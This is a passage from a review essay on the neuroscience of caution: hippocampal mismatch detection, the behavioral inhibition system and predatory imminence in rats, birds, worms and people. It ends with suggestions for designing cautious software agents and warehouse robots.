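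The people who watched clips beforehand also learned that some would change in the scanner, so they had a reason to check each clip against memory. People seeing everything for the first time had no such reason, which weakens the comparison a little. Varga and colleagues also leave open whether the hippocampus would respond when general knowledge allows a very exact prediction, as it does for the routine at airport security.

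The midbrain results do not fit the dopamine loop neatly. In people who had watched nothing beforehand, the midbrain responded without any signal from the hippocampus. Lisman and Grace can accept this, since they never claimed that the hippocampus was the only influence on dopamine neurons. It is harder for them to explain why, when a typical action contradicted only the memory of a clip, the hippocampus responded strongly but the midbrain did not respond reliably. However, the midbrain difference was in the expected direction, and with 30 people the margin of error was wide enough to include a real response.

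### Detecting a change without fearing it

Comparison may be a smaller part of what the hippocampus does than supporters of the comparator theory suggest. Cheng (2013), in *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory*, points out that CA1 cannot compare anything if it loses either of its two main inputs. Because nearly all hippocampal output passes through CA1, cutting either input should do about as much harm as removing the whole hippocampus if comparison is CA1's main job. It does less. For example, mice whose CA3 neurons cannot signal to CA1 still learn where a platform is hidden in a pool, and animals that lack the direct entorhinal input still learn to fear a place where they received a shock. This is good evidence that CA1 does other things, but it does not show that CA1 makes no comparisons. These experiments also tested memory rather than caution. To test whether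 the comparator produces caution, researchers would have to cut one input and see whether the animal still hesitates when a familiar place changes.

Few of the experiments measured hesitation, and some were unlikely to produce it. In *The cognitive nuances of surprising events*, Valenti, Mikus and Klausberger (2018) recorded from 192 CA1 neurons in 11 mice running along a familiar virtual corridor, and found that unexpected wall patterns, odors and rewards changed the neurons' firing. They chose vanilla as the odor because mice approached it or were indifferent to it, unlike peppermint, and the new reward was a sweeter drink. CA1 neurons evidently respond to surprises that an animal has no reason to avoid.

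Experiments that interfere with the hippocampus do not show that it restrains animals either. Lisman and Grace cite work in which stimulating the hippocampal region made animals explore more, much as novelty does. In studies that Kätzel and colleagues review, permanent damage made rodents run around more in new places, as if a restraint had been removed, but temporarily silencing the ventral part of the hippocampus made them run around less. In one study, silencing it blocked the dopamine response to a new place but left exploration unchanged. Distance run is a poor measure of caution, since a frightened animal may freeze or flee.

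Of the evidence in this section, the slower reactions in Kumaran and Maguire's experiment come closest to a pause, but they could just as well reflect distraction. A mismatch signal is also brief, whereas some of Heinrich's ravens and Wallace and Barnett's black rats held back for days. Even if a mismatch starts such long delays, something else must sustain them.

The black rats' behavior also partly tests the comparator theory. The rats ignored new objects that replaced familiar ones. A comparator could explain this once replacements had become routine, just as the CA1 neurons stopped responding to a platform that always moved. It does not as easily explain why the rats ignored the first replacement, which should have contradicted a settled memory.

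Even so, a mismatch could give an animal a reason to investigate. Participants in Varga and colleagues' study often remembered that something odd had happened without remembering what it was. One participant might say that a woman had put "something strange" into the washing machine. An animal that knows only that something is odd would benefit from looking again before acting.

### The same error in a world model

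Many world models work similarly to this circuit. They compress what the agent observes into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and compute the prediction error as the distance between the predicted latent state and the observed one.

CA3 plays roughly the part of the predictor, the entorhinal cortex supplies the observation, and CA1 measures the distance. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting the hebbian mistake*, built a simulated hippocampus that makes the parallel more exact. In each cycle of about a fifth of a second, CA3 first drives CA1 with what it recalls, and the entorhinal cortex then drives CA1 with the actual input. The difference determines how much each connection from CA3 to CA1 changes:

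change in connection = CA3 activity × (CA1 activity driven by input − CA1 activity driven by recall)

When recall matches the input, the difference is zero and learning stops. Engineers train artificial neural networks on the same principle. Zheng and colleagues also applied it to learning within CA3, and their simulated hippocampus then learned faster and stored more memories than their earlier version. But the error in their model only drives learning and does not halt behavior.

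The two systems differ most in where their predictions come from. A world model's training blends all its data, so it mainly predicts what usually happens. After training on thousands of laundry videos, it would probably make a large error at the flowers, as the cortex seems to, but the hippocampus did not react to them in people new to the clip. Conversely, if a valve in a particular factory has always been closed and is open today, a model that has learned only about valves in general may not detect anything unusual unless the agent also keeps a record of that factory.

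An agent with only a hippocampus-like detector would have the opposite problem. On its first day in the factory, it would have no memories of the place for a fire in the control room to contradict, so it could miss the fire. Real animals are evidently less limited, since Cheng cites several studies in which CA1 activity rose when rats entered new environments. The rats may have carried over expectations from places they knew, or CA1 may respond to novelty in more than one way. It would be sensible to give an artificial agent both detectors, so that it can compare events with what is normal in general and with its memories of the particular place.

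Even with both, the agent could still get used to something dangerous. After people had watched the odd clips twice and described them once, no brain region that Varga and colleagues examined responded more to the odd actions than to the typical ones. About an hour of preparation had removed the effect of a lifetime's knowledge. If an agent's world model keeps learning during deployment, its surprise signal could fade in the same way.

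The size of the error is also an uncertain guide to how careful an agent should be. A change that the model discards when compressing its input into the latent state produces no error, however dangerous the change is. *Spatial and semantic memory reorganize a hippocampal long-axis gradient* reports that people could more easily tell altered sequences from the remembered originals when objects had moved further in position or meaning. Responding more to larger mismatches is useful for detecting change, but a small change can matter more than a large one, as when a warning light comes on in an otherwise familiar room. A large error may also be noise, which an agent has to distinguish from a real change.

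The prediction error also doesn't determine whether the agent should approach or hold back. The curiosity bonuses described earlier reward an agent for this same error, so a large error leads it to approach. Gray's comparator instead stops the action when it detects a mismatch, and a designer who wants caution would have to add a similar rule.

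## Caution as the outcome of conflicting goals: the behavioral inhibition system

Gray's comparator was part of a larger theory about why animals stop, which he based on the effects of anti-anxiety drugs. He reasoned that if these drugs weaken only some kinds of behavior, those kinds probably depend on the brain system that produces anxiety, which he called the behavioral inhibition system (BIS). In the 1982 version of the theory, a mismatch could trigger the BIS. In Gray and McNaughton's 2000 version, the trigger is a conflict between goals, typically between approaching something and avoiding it.

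### A system defined by drugs

McNaughton's *Fear, anxiety and their disorders* traces the theory back to the psychologist Neal Miller, who in the 1940s gave hungry rats both food and electric shocks in a straight alley. The rats ran part of the way and then dithered. Miller explained this with two tendencies, approach and avoidance, which both grow stronger toward the goal, but avoidance more steeply. Approach is stronger far from the goal, so the rat advances until avoidance becomes equally strong, and gets stuck there. The barbiturate sodium amylobarbitone moved this point without abolishing either tendency, which suggested that a third system adjusts the balance between them.

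By 1970 Gray had concluded that the same drug reduces the effects of punishment in passive avoidance, where the animal has to hold back to stay safe, but not in active avoidance, where it has to act. Damage to the hippocampus had very similar effects. McNaughton points out that Gray had tested only one drug and a handful of behaviors.

Barbiturates also sedate, so a change in behavior need not come from reduced anxiety. McNaughton (2014), in *Development of a theoretically-derived human anxiety syndrome biomarker*, avoids this problem by comparing drugs that act on different receptors. Unlike buspirone, benzodiazepines relax muscles and can be addictive, but both relieve generalized anxiety. If both change a behavior, he attributes that behavior to the BIS. Both also slow the theta rhythm, a regular electrical wave in the rat's hippocampus. McNaughton's laboratory found the same slowing with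 every effective anti-anxiety drug it tested and with none of the other drugs.

This method makes the theory partly circular. If the BIS is defined as the system that anti-anxiety drugs act on, then the fact that these drugs reduce hesitation can't show that the BIS causes it. Studies of brain damage and recordings of brain activity provide better evidence.

### Why the trigger changed, and why novelty counts

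Miller's rats show why mismatch alone is a poor trigger for caution. They stopped even though they had learned what the alley held and nothing contradicted their expectations. Conversely, the mice described earlier, whose CA1 neurons responded to an unexpectedly sweet drink, had a mismatch but no reason to hold back. A system that responds to conflict between goals would stop the rats and let the mice drink.

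An unfamiliar object creates a conflict if it both attracts and repels an animal, for example because it might be food but might also bite. Heinrich's hand-reared ravens approached every strange object within minutes but leapt about before touching it, so both tendencies were evidently active. On this account, an animal with no interest in a new object would stay away rather than hesitate in front of it. The latency test makes a conflict likely by putting food beside the object.

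### One conflict, step by step

McNaughton and Corr (2014), in *Approach, avoidance, and their conflict*, describe how the system works. With a new object as the example, the steps are:

1. The object arouses approach and avoidance at similar strength. The difference between the two determines what the animal does, so it is unlikely to do either. Their sum determines its arousal, so it stands still in a state of high alert.
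2. The BIS detects the conflict and inhibits both actions.
3. It raises the weight of negative outcomes, which makes the animal more averse to risk.
4. Arousal rises further, and the animal begins risk assessment, such as scanning and sniffing. It may also groom or do something else that serves neither goal.
5. What it finds out strengthens one goal or weakens the other, until one clearly wins and the animal advances or leaves.

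The third step is the least obvious, and a small calculation shows what it does. Let the animal's tendency to advance be

approach − weight × avoidance

where the weight is normally 1. Suppose that a raven's approach tendency is 12 minus its distance from a carcass in meters, and its avoidance tendency is 16 minus twice that distance. The numbers are invented, but avoidance has the steeper slope, as in Miller's experiments.

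| Distance | Approach | Avoidance | Result at weight 1 | Result at weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 4 | 0 | Advance (+4) | Advance (+4) |
| 6 m | 6 | 4 | Advance (+2) | Tie (0) |
| 4 m | 8 | 8 | Tie (0) | Retreat (−4) |
| 2 m | 10 | 12 | Retreat (−2) | Retreat (−8) |

The raven walks up to 4 meters and stops, because its tendencies to approach and to avoid are both at 8 there. The conflict raises the weight on avoidance to 1.5, so avoidance now counts for 12 and the raven backs away, but only to 6 meters, where the two tendencies balance again and it can keep watching. If it sees nothing alarming and its avoidance falls by half, approach is stronger at every distance, even with the higher weight, and the raven walks all the way in. If something moves and the raven's avoidance doubles, it backs off to about 7 meters.

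So a bird that learns nothing ends up farther away than where it first stopped, and only reassuring information brings it closer. McNaughton and Corr give no rule for how far the weight should rise or how long the animal should keep looking.

### Fear and anxiety as opposite directions

Gray and McNaughton use "fear" for the state of an animal leaving danger and "anxiety" for the state of one approaching it, whereas ordinary speech treats the two as near synonyms or anxiety as a weaker fear. Only anxiety involves the BIS. An anxious animal holds back, assesses risk, or stays quietly still in a posture that differs from freezing. Freezing, fighting and fleeing belong to fear, which a separate fight-flight-freeze system produces.

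Robert and Caroline Blanchard found a difference of this kind when they introduced a cat to rats living in a burrow system with a visible interior. Anti-anxiety drugs changed the rats' behavior when the cat might be around, but not when it was present. This could mean that anxiety is a response to distant or uncertain threats, and the pharmacologist Frederico Graeff built a model on that idea. McNaughton objects that Miller's rats showed the conflict that the drugs affect even though they faced a known reward and a known shock. He also argues that the drugs affect anxious behavior however close the threat is. He therefore treats distance as a second dimension, which determines how intense the defense is in either direction.

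If he is right, the same object at the same distance can produce either state. A rat that comes across a strange object on its way out of a room only needs to get past it. If the object lies between the rat and its food, the rat has to deal with it, and the BIS should become active.

### Brain damage that resembles a drug

The main evidence for placing the BIS in the hippocampus is a comparison across many tasks. In *Behavioural effects of large septo-hippocampal lesions*, an appendix to their book, Gray and McNaughton (2000) review hundreds of experiments on animals with damage to the hippocampus or to the septum, a neighboring region that controls the theta rhythm. They look for effects common to both kinds of damage and compare these with the effects of anti-anxiety drugs. The table gives some of the results for the hippocampus.

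| Behavior | Hippocampal damage | Anti-anxiety drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back to avoid a shock | Worse | Worse |
| Shuttling between two compartments to avoid a shock | Better | Better |
| Running one way to avoid a shock | No clear change | No clear change |
| Reacting when an expected reward fails to arrive | No change | No change |
| Finding a hidden platform in a pool | Worse | Worse |
| Aggression that shock did not provoke | Usually lower | Higher with older drugs |
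| Arousal | No sign of change | Lower |

The improvement in shuttling is the most informative result. To avoid the next shock, the rat has to run back into a compartment where it recently received one, so a less reluctant rat does better. Loss of fear alone would not improve shuttling, because a rat that did not fear shocks would have no reason to run. Damage to the amygdala makes shuttling worse. Gray and McNaughton also note that researchers collected most of the data after Gray proposed the link in 1970, so he could not have fitted the theory to those results.

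The aggression and arousal results do not match. Gray and McNaughton suggest that the drugs lower arousal by acting directly on the amygdala. That would mean the hippocampus produces only some of the BIS's effects.

Nearly every task gave mixed results, and Gray and McNaughton explain many of the exceptions by how much conflict each version of the task involved. In one experiment, rats with damage to the fibers that connect the hippocampus to other regions learned normally to stay still in a running wheel to avoid shock. They had brief trouble only if they had first learned to run to avoid it. In another, septal damage did not make rats touch an electrified probe more often, perhaps because they had little reason to approach it. This explanation is plausible, but Gray and McNaughton identified the conflict after seeing the results. The researchers who ran the wheel experiment attributed their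 results to spatial demands instead.

The theory has much better support for familiar dangers than for unfamiliar objects. One study in the review found that hippocampal damage reduced neophobia. In another, from 1993, rats could leave a familiar nest box to explore a new alley for an hour, and those with hippocampal damage were no less neophobic than the others. However, they made more and shorter visits and repeated nearly the same movements each time, which looks more like a failure to investigate flexibly than a loss of caution.

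### A game with a sleeping predator

In *Human Hippocampus Arbitrates Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, Bach, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2014) turned the animal tests into a computer game. The player moves around a grid to collect tokens worth money while a predator sleeps in one corner, and the opposite corner is safe. If the predator wakes and catches the player, the player loses all the tokens from that round. In three experiments with 24, 25 and 19 healthy volunteers, people kept farther from more dangerous predators and became more cautious as they had more tokens to lose.

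The team then compared seven people with epilepsy and hippocampal scarring with 12 healthy controls. The patients spent less time in and around the safe corner and became less cautious relative to the controls as each round went on. When the predator woke, it caught the patients 96% of the time and the controls 72%. Yet the patients rated the predators' danger about as accurately as the controls did, so they seem to have known the risk but not held back enough. But the sample is small, and all seven patients took epilepsy drugs that might reduce anxiety. Bach and colleagues also could not rule out slight damage to the amygdala.

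*Hippocampal Representation of Threat Features and Behavior in a Human Approach–Avoidance Conflict* (Abivardi, Khemka and Bach, 2020) cites earlier work in which lorazepam, a benzodiazepine, reduced caution in this game and amygdala damage seemed to do the same. The drug result connects the game to the BIS, but the amygdala result makes it harder to attribute caution specifically to the hippocampus.

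Part of the trouble is that the game mixes several actions. A player who spends too long in the open may have gone out too readily or come back too slowly. In *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior*, Bach, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019) separated the two with a smaller game. The player starts in a safe square, decides whether to fetch a token one step away, and then returns. They tested one man with damage confined to the hippocampus on both sides, one woman with damage almost confined to the amygdala on both sides, and three people whose surgery had affected both regions on one side. Each had a matched control group.

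When he had a lot to lose, the man with hippocampal damage went out for tokens more readily than any of his nine controls. The woman decided normally whether to go out, but she retreated more slowly than 90% of her controls. She had also looked incautious in the older game, possibly because she retreated slowly there too. The three surgical patients tended to show both effects. Conclusions from single patients are fragile. The man also had severe memory loss, but he almost certainly understood the game, because he behaved much like his controls when little was at stake.

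### Detecting a conflict and stopping

The BIS is supposed to monitor for conflict, inhibit action and start information gathering. In *Parsing the Role of the Hippocampus in Approach–Avoidance Conflict*, Loh, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) tried to separate these functions by scanning 20 people as they considered gambles. Each gamble showed tokens worth 10 pence apiece, one of which might hide a bomb. Taking a gamble with a bomb cost 120 pence, and rejecting it cost nothing. Players could pay 20 pence to look under half of the tokens before deciding. In a comparison condition, people saw the same displays but only guessed whether there was a bomb, with no penalty for a wrong answer.

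The lower part of the anterior hippocampus (the front end in humans) was more active when people rejected a gamble that could cost them money, but not when they only answered that there was a bomb. Activity in the upper part varied with the difference in value between the options. This relationship was stronger when people could lose money, mainly on trials where they did not reject the gamble. Loh and colleagues interpret the upper signal as monitoring and the lower one as control of avoidance. The two signals were close together, and the scans were too coarse to assign them firmly to subdivisions of the hippocampus.

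Frontal, parietal and striatal regions were more active when people paid to look, but no part of the hippocampus was. People looked about equally often whether or not they could lose. These results count against the claim that the hippocampus starts risk assessment. But paying for a quick look is very different from a mouse stretching its nose toward a strange object, and the results do not rule out a hippocampal role in the mouse's behavior.

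Drug studies also suggest that people can stop a movement just as well when their brain responds less to conflicting goals. McNaughton describes a rhythm over the right frontal cortex that increases when people's goals conflict in a simple task where they sometimes have to cancel a movement. Benzodiazepines and drugs that act like buspirone both reduced this rhythm without changing how well people stopped.

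### A rat in front of a robot

In *Dorsal hippocampus represents locations to avoid as well as locations to approach*, Calvin, Erickson and colleagues (2025) recorded from CA1 neurons in six rats that ran along a track between a nest and a distant feeder. A robot with jaws and a tail guarded the feeder. It stood still for two days, and over the next four it sometimes screeched and surged forward as a rat came near.

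After the first attack, the rats waited longer in the nest, paused on the track and sometimes turned back before reaching the robot. Many CA1 neurons fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place, so the researchers could use their firing to estimate which place the hippocampus was representing, even when the rat was somewhere else. While the rats hesitated in the nest, brief bursts of activity represented the robot's location more than they had before the attacks. Just before a rat turned back, the activity represented the robot and the point on the track where attacks began. During pauses, it represented both the robot and the feeder, as one would expect if avoiding the robot conflicted with getting food.

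The bursts in the nest still represented the robot on the last two days, when the rats no longer waited unusually long. This timing does not fit the idea that the bursts were worries that kept the rats at home. The attack had changed which places the neurons responded to, and this change alone could explain the bursts.

The team gave five other rats diazepam, a benzodiazepine. These rats turned back and paused less, as the BIS theory predicts, but the attack still made them wait longer in the nest. If that wait was passive avoidance, the drug should have shortened it.

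The two days with the motionless robot are a small test of novelty. The rats ran as many laps as they had without the robot and paused slightly less. By contrast, many of Wallace and Barnett's wild-born black rats held back for days when an object appeared in an empty arm. Calvin's rats were laboratory animals that earned all their food on the track, so perhaps approach was too strong, or avoidance too weak, for any conflict to arise.

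### Conflict, threat or reward

Researchers still disagree about what the ventral hippocampus in rodents, which corresponds to the anterior hippocampus in humans, contributes to this kind of caution. It may inhibit action when it detects a conflict, as Gray and McNaughton proposed. It may instead represent the threat, leaving other regions to act on it, or suppress the representation of the reward. Damage would make an animal bolder in all three cases, so the patients' boldness alone doesn't show which is correct.

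Some brain activity supports the threat account. In the 2014 study, activity in the left anterior hippocampus rose with the predator's danger, and the signal was stronger in people who thought the predators more dangerous. Calvin's recordings also show that the hippocampus represents a threat's location, although they came from the dorsal part. But when Abivardi and colleagues varied both the chance of capture and the size of the loss, the signal tracked people's avoidance decisions more closely than it tracked either variable. The behavior of the man with hippocampal damage is also evidence against the threat account. Healthy players return faster when the danger is greater, so someone who could not represent the threat should return slowly, and he did not. However, his amygdala was intact and may have registered the threat independently.

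There is less evidence for the reward account. After the robot's attacks, the bursts in the nest represented the feeder less. Bach and colleagues also mention rodents that responded faster after hippocampal damage in tasks with reward and no threat. But Gray and McNaughton found that such damage usually does not change how fast rats run toward reliable food, which is hard to explain if the hippocampus constantly restrains attraction to reward.

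On balance, the human evidence favors a role for the hippocampus in the decision to hold back, though not necessarily in detecting the conflict. The hippocampus may also have more than one of these roles. Loh and colleagues found their avoidance signal near CA1, while Abivardi and colleagues found theirs in CA2 and CA3 but not in CA1. In rats, damage to CA1 and damage to CA3 can have opposite effects on caution, and damaging the whole hippocampus would obscure this difference.

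A better test would keep the threat constant and raise the reward in steps. A threat signal should then stay flat, and a signal that suppresses reward should keep rising. A conflict signal should rise until approach and avoidance are equal, then fall once the reward is clearly worth the risk. Bach's group used predator games that held each token's value constant and varied the threat. In Loh's game, each extra token raised both the possible winnings and the chance of a bomb.

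### Stopping in order to find out

The most useful feature of the BIS for a designer is that it connects stopping to information gathering. When two goals conflict, the animal stops, looks for information that would resolve the conflict, and moves on once it finds it. Similarly, a software agent about to delete an unfamiliar folder could stop, check what the folder contains and which programs use it, and then delete it or leave it alone. A simple rule to stop at anything unfamiliar includes no way to decide when to continue.

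To detect conflicting goals, an agent has to keep possible gain and possible harm separate. Many reinforcement learning agents combine them into a single expected value. An action with a gain of 8 and a harm of 8 then has the same value as one with no consequences, and the agent can't tell that only the first deserves a closer look. In McNaughton and Corr's model, the difference between approach and avoidance guides the choice, while their sum indicates how much is at stake. An agent could compute both the difference and the sum from separate estimates of gain and harm.

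The agent also needs some expectation of harm from unfamiliar things, or no conflict will arise. Calvin's rats ran past the motionless robot, and an agent with a hazard prior near zero would likewise carry on without caution. Even when the BIS prompts an animal to investigate, looking may not resolve the conflict. Miller's rats could learn nothing more about the food or the shock, so they kept hesitating. An artificial agent would therefore need a limit on how long it looks and a safe action to take when time runs out, such as leaving the folder alone and asking its user.

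## Caution as the mildest stage of defense against predators

The psychologists Fanselow and Lester gave the main role to the distance of a threat, which Gray and McNaughton treated as secondary to the conflict between goals. In their 1988 theory, Fanselow and Lester proposed that an animal chooses among its defenses according to predatory imminence, which is how close it judges an attack to be in space, time and likelihood. Wary exploration is the mildest of these defenses, and struggling to escape a predator's grip is the most extreme.

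### Three stages

A predator has to search for prey, find it and then catch it. Fanselow and Lester divided defense into three matching stages: pre-encounter, post-encounter and circa-strike (around the time of the strike). The table describes rats and mostly follows Fanselow's *Emotion, motivation and function* (2018).

| | Pre-encounter | Post-encounter | Circa-strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Entering a place where a predator might be | Detecting a predator or a sign of imminent danger | Contact with a predator, or a strike about to land |
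| Typical behavior | Vigilance, stretched approach, fewer and larger meals, retreat to the nest | Freezing, often in a corner | Screaming, jumping, flight, or fighting if there is no way out |
| Main brain regions | Prefrontal cortex, ventral hippocampus | Amygdala, bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, ventral periaqueductal gray | Dorsal periaqueductal gray, superior colliculus |
| Fanselow's name for the state | Anxiety | Fear | Panic |

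The periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region, organizes defensive actions, and the neighboring superior colliculus supplies sensory information. Fanselow distinguishes "anxiety" from "fear" by how imminent the threat is, whereas Gray and McNaughton distinguish them by whether the animal is moving toward the threat or away from it.

*Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* (Smith, Markowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiments behind the evidence on meals. Rats lived for long periods with a safe nest and a feeding area, where they pressed a lever for food and sometimes received a shock. When shocks were rare, the rats ate less often but took larger meals, so they maintained their weight while spending less time at risk. When shocks became more likely, the rats ate less and lost weight. Shocks at about this higher likelihood also make rats freeze. The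 shock itself stayed the same throughout, so the change in its likelihood alone seems to have moved the rats from the first stage to the second.

Imminence therefore depends on more than physical distance. A gazelle flees from a lion sooner than from a hyena, according to the Fanselow Lab's *Predatory Imminence Continuum*, and a predator's speed also matters. Learning can change imminence within a single trial, even for a threat that the animal's ancestors never met, such as the attacking robot described earlier. Imminence is the animal's own estimate, so an animal that misjudges a threat will also choose the wrong defense.

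### The same mice at every stage

Hoffman, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *Anxiety, fear, panic*, tested the same 16 mice at all three stages. On the first day, half the mice received ten shocks to the feet without warning over an hour, while the others spent the hour in the same kind of box but received none. Over the next four days, all the mice took the same tests.

| Stage | Test | How the previously shocked mice differed |
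|---|---|---|
| Pre-encounter | Twelve minutes in an unfamiliar arena, with a bright light at one end for the middle four | Moved more slowly in the second minute, but spent no more time away from the light |
| Post-encounter | One shock in a new box, then a return to it the next day | Froze more on their return |
| Circa-strike | Sixteen ten-second bursts of white noise in the first day's box | Froze between bursts and made sudden rapid movements when the noise began |

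A single stressful hour strengthened all three kinds of defense, as expected if they belong to a single system. The evidence for the first stage is thin, though, because the groups differed in speed during only one of the twelve minutes. In the last test, the mice heard the noise in a box where only one group had received shocks, so the result depends on their memory of that place as well as any general effect of stress. The experiment also tested each stage with its own procedure, in one of three settings, so it can't show that a threat becoming more imminent is enough to move a mouse from one stage to the next.

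### Where wary exploration belongs

The Blanchards, who ran the burrow experiment, counted both detecting and analyzing a threat as risk assessment. According to *Human threat circuits*, rats and mice assess risk when they encounter a partial cue, such as a predator's smell, which they turn toward and investigate. When a predator is close, they flee, or freeze if they have no escape route.

McNaughton and Corr (2018), in *Survival circuits and risk assessment*, arrange the parts of risk assessment by distance from the threat. A rat crouches and sniffs or stretches forward when the threat is near, and rears up to look around when the threat is less immediate. If the threat is remote, the animal plans and searches its memory instead, which is most obvious in people. Risk assessment therefore occurs across much of the range of distances. McNaughton and Corr disagree with Fanselow about the stretched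 approach. He places it in the pre-encounter stage, which he links to the prefrontal cortex and ventral hippocampus, while they treat it as a response to a nearby threat and assign it to the periaqueductal gray.

An unfamiliar object is hard to place on the continuum because it can be very near while an attack remains unlikely. Hoffman and colleagues count slow movement in a new arena as pre-encounter defense. McNaughton and Corr count the exploration of new objects as risk assessment, which they attribute to a lack of information rather than to any particular threat. But Fanselow says that past experience of predators or other threats triggers the pre-encounter stage, and Heinrich's hand-reared ravens presumably had little such experience when they leapt about in front of harmless objects. The theory can explain the ravens' behavior only if animals can also inherit an expectation of danger.

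Novelty may not belong to any one stage of defense. Trott, Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional and unconditional components of aversively motivated freezing, flight and darting*, shocked mice in a box and later played them white noise there for the first time. The mice burst into rapid movement, while mice that had never been shocked reacted much less to the same unfamiliar noise. Novelty may intensify whatever defense is already under way, so that a frightened animal bolts from something it would investigate if calm. This would also fit the fish that became afraid of new things after several days of alarm cues.

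### Fast reactions and slow evaluation

A rat cannot freeze and flee at the same time. According to the Fanselow Lab, the brain regions behind these two defenses inhibit each other, which lets the animal switch quickly between them.

McNaughton and Corr describe a similar relationship between fast circuits in the periaqueductal gray, hypothalamus and amygdala, and slower evaluation in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. Each can activate the other, but inhibition runs mainly from the slower regions to the faster ones. When the cortex has a better response available, it blocks the behavior that the fast circuit would produce without turning the circuit off. For example, someone who mistakes a coat on a door for an intruder may stay put after recognizing it, with their heart still pounding. McNaughton and Corr present part of this account as what one should expect, and say that researchers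 have not yet worked out exactly how the higher regions control risk assessment.

Fanselow describes suppression in the other direction, arguing that strong fear takes over consciousness and allows only defenses that evolution has already tested. Rats easily learn to press a lever for food, but frightened rats often fail to learn to press it to avoid a shock. Damage to their fear circuits often makes them better at avoiding the shock. If both accounts are right, careful evaluation is possible while a threat is distant and becomes harder as the threat approaches.

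### From worms to people

Quach, Hughes and Chalasani (2025), in *Interdependence between SEB-3 receptor and NLP-49 peptides*, observed behavior from all three stages in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode worm with no amygdala or cortex. They put one worm in a small arena with a patch of edible bacteria and four predatory worms that guard such patches and bite. When bitten, the worm innately sped away, often leaving the patch and returning later. Over several hours, the worms also learned to feed with only their mouths at the edge of the patch and their bodies stretched outside it, which Quach and colleagues count as post-encounter defense.

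Researchers tested the pre-encounter stage by moving worms to a new patch without predators. Worms that had spent four hours with predators, in an arena with a narrow exit, waited longer to enter the new patch and explored less of it. Worms without that experience entered almost at once, so an unfamiliar patch alone did not make them cautious. Only the deadliest of the four predator strains tested triggered all three kinds of defense within the usual test times.

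The arenas were nearly the same throughout, so this study comes closer than the mouse study to testing the whole continuum in one setting. It shows that the sequence doesn't require a mammal's brain. However, the researchers chose which behavior would represent each stage, and a worm that keeps its distance while feeding is not doing the same thing as a rat that freezes.

Studies of people test smaller parts of the theory. Smith and colleagues compare shopping during the COVID-19 pandemic to the rats' meals, citing a survey in which people who felt more threatened shopped less often and bought more each time. They also compare staying at home to freezing, but this is only an analogy because governments had ordered people to stay home.

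Maithani and Asthana (2026), in *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment*, had 39 people explore a virtual city on a desktop screen. From time to time a figure ran at them, and they had seven seconds to press a key for "fight" or "flight". They responded in 1.58 seconds on average when the figure was near and they had no way out, and in 2.05 seconds when it was far and they could escape. They chose to fight about 70% of the time, and neither distance nor an escape route reliably changed the choice. Nothing happened whichever key they pressed, so fighting carried no risk. The study suggests that people decide faster when a threat is imminent, but it is a poor test of which defense they would choose in real danger.

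A real penalty produced something closer to freezing. Stegmann and Gamer (2026), in *Electrocortical and Physiological Correlates of Memory and Attention*, showed 60 people a colored cue that signaled an unavoidable shock, no shock, or a shock they could avoid by pressing a key fast enough. While people waited to avoid a shock, their hearts slowed, their eyes moved less and their brain activity indicated closer visual attention. Stegmann and Gamer interpret this stillness as an alert state that sharpens perception and prepares a person to act. This state did not help people remember the faces they saw while waiting.

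### Whether the stages hold up

Some researchers doubt that each level of threat has its own defense. In one experiment that Trott and colleagues discuss, rats froze and darted in response to a tone that signaled shock, and females darted more than males. The researchers concluded that freezing and darting compete at the same level of threat. Other researchers found that mice froze at a tone and ran at the noise that followed it, apparently because they had learned to run.

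Trott and colleagues repeated the mouse experiment with added control groups. In one comparison, mice that had received shocks without any noise ran more in response to the noise than mice that had heard it just before each shock. The reverse would be expected if running were a learned response to the noise. They concluded that a frightened mouse freezes until something changes suddenly, and then flees. They found no major difference between the sexes among the 31 mice that had heard the noise before each shock.

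This reply explains the sudden burst of movement when the noise begins well, but is less convincing for the slower movements later in the noise, which did depend partly on learning. Trott and colleagues suggest that these mice were moving to a corner to freeze. Sex differences also appear in other experiments. In *Conditioned flight response in female rats to naturalistic threat is estrous-cycle dependent*, learned flight from a predator-like threat persisted mainly in females at one point in their reproductive cycle. *Male and female mice display consistent lifelong ability* reports that both sexes escaped a looming threat in the same way, but males then tended to freeze in the shelter while females went back to exploring.

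In the worms, altering a gene for one signaling receptor changed how they reacted to bites but had no clear effect on their caution at a new patch, which suggests that the stages are at least partly separate. The broad order of the stages therefore seems better supported than any fixed list of behaviors. An animal's behavior at a given stage also depends on its species, whether it can escape, and sometimes its sex.

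### A ladder of responses for a robot

Many machines have a single switch between acting and stopping. The continuum suggests a ladder instead, on which an agent slows down, looks, stops or withdraws, with a separate trigger for each step. For a warehouse robot, one simple measure of imminence is

time to contact = distance ÷ closing speed

A crate 6 meters ahead of a robot moving at 2 meters per second is 3 seconds away. A forklift at the same distance, driving toward the robot at the same speed, is 1.5 seconds away. The thresholds below are invented, and a real warehouse would have to set its own.

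| Step | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The aisle has had a recent accident or does not match the robot's map | Halve speed to 1 meter per second |
| Look | Something unidentified is ahead, more than 3 seconds away | View it from another angle and check the inventory records |
| Stop | It is 3 seconds away and still unidentified | Brake, flash a light and call a person |
| Withdraw | Something is coming at the robot, or the robot is blocking a route people need | Back along the path it has just traveled to a marked bay |

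Suppose the robot enters an aisle where another machine spilled its load last week. It slows down before it has detected anything wrong, as an animal does in the pre-encounter stage. It then sees a dark patch six meters ahead that could be a shadow or oil. At its reduced speed, the robot has 3 seconds to look before it must stop. If it sees that the patch is a shadow, it drives on. If it still cannot tell, it stops 3 meters short and calls for help. If a forklift then backs toward it from the far end of the aisle, it withdraws. With only a single switch between driving and stopping, the robot would have to stop at every shadow or risk driving through oil.

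A robot's designer should not copy the way fear lowers an animal's threshold for flight, because a robot already on alert might then lurch backward when someone turned on a light. Letting slow evaluation override every fast reaction, as the cortex sometimes can, would also be risky. The robot's planner could reasonably cancel a slowdown, but it should not be able to cancel an emergency stop, since it might have mistaken a person for a shadow.

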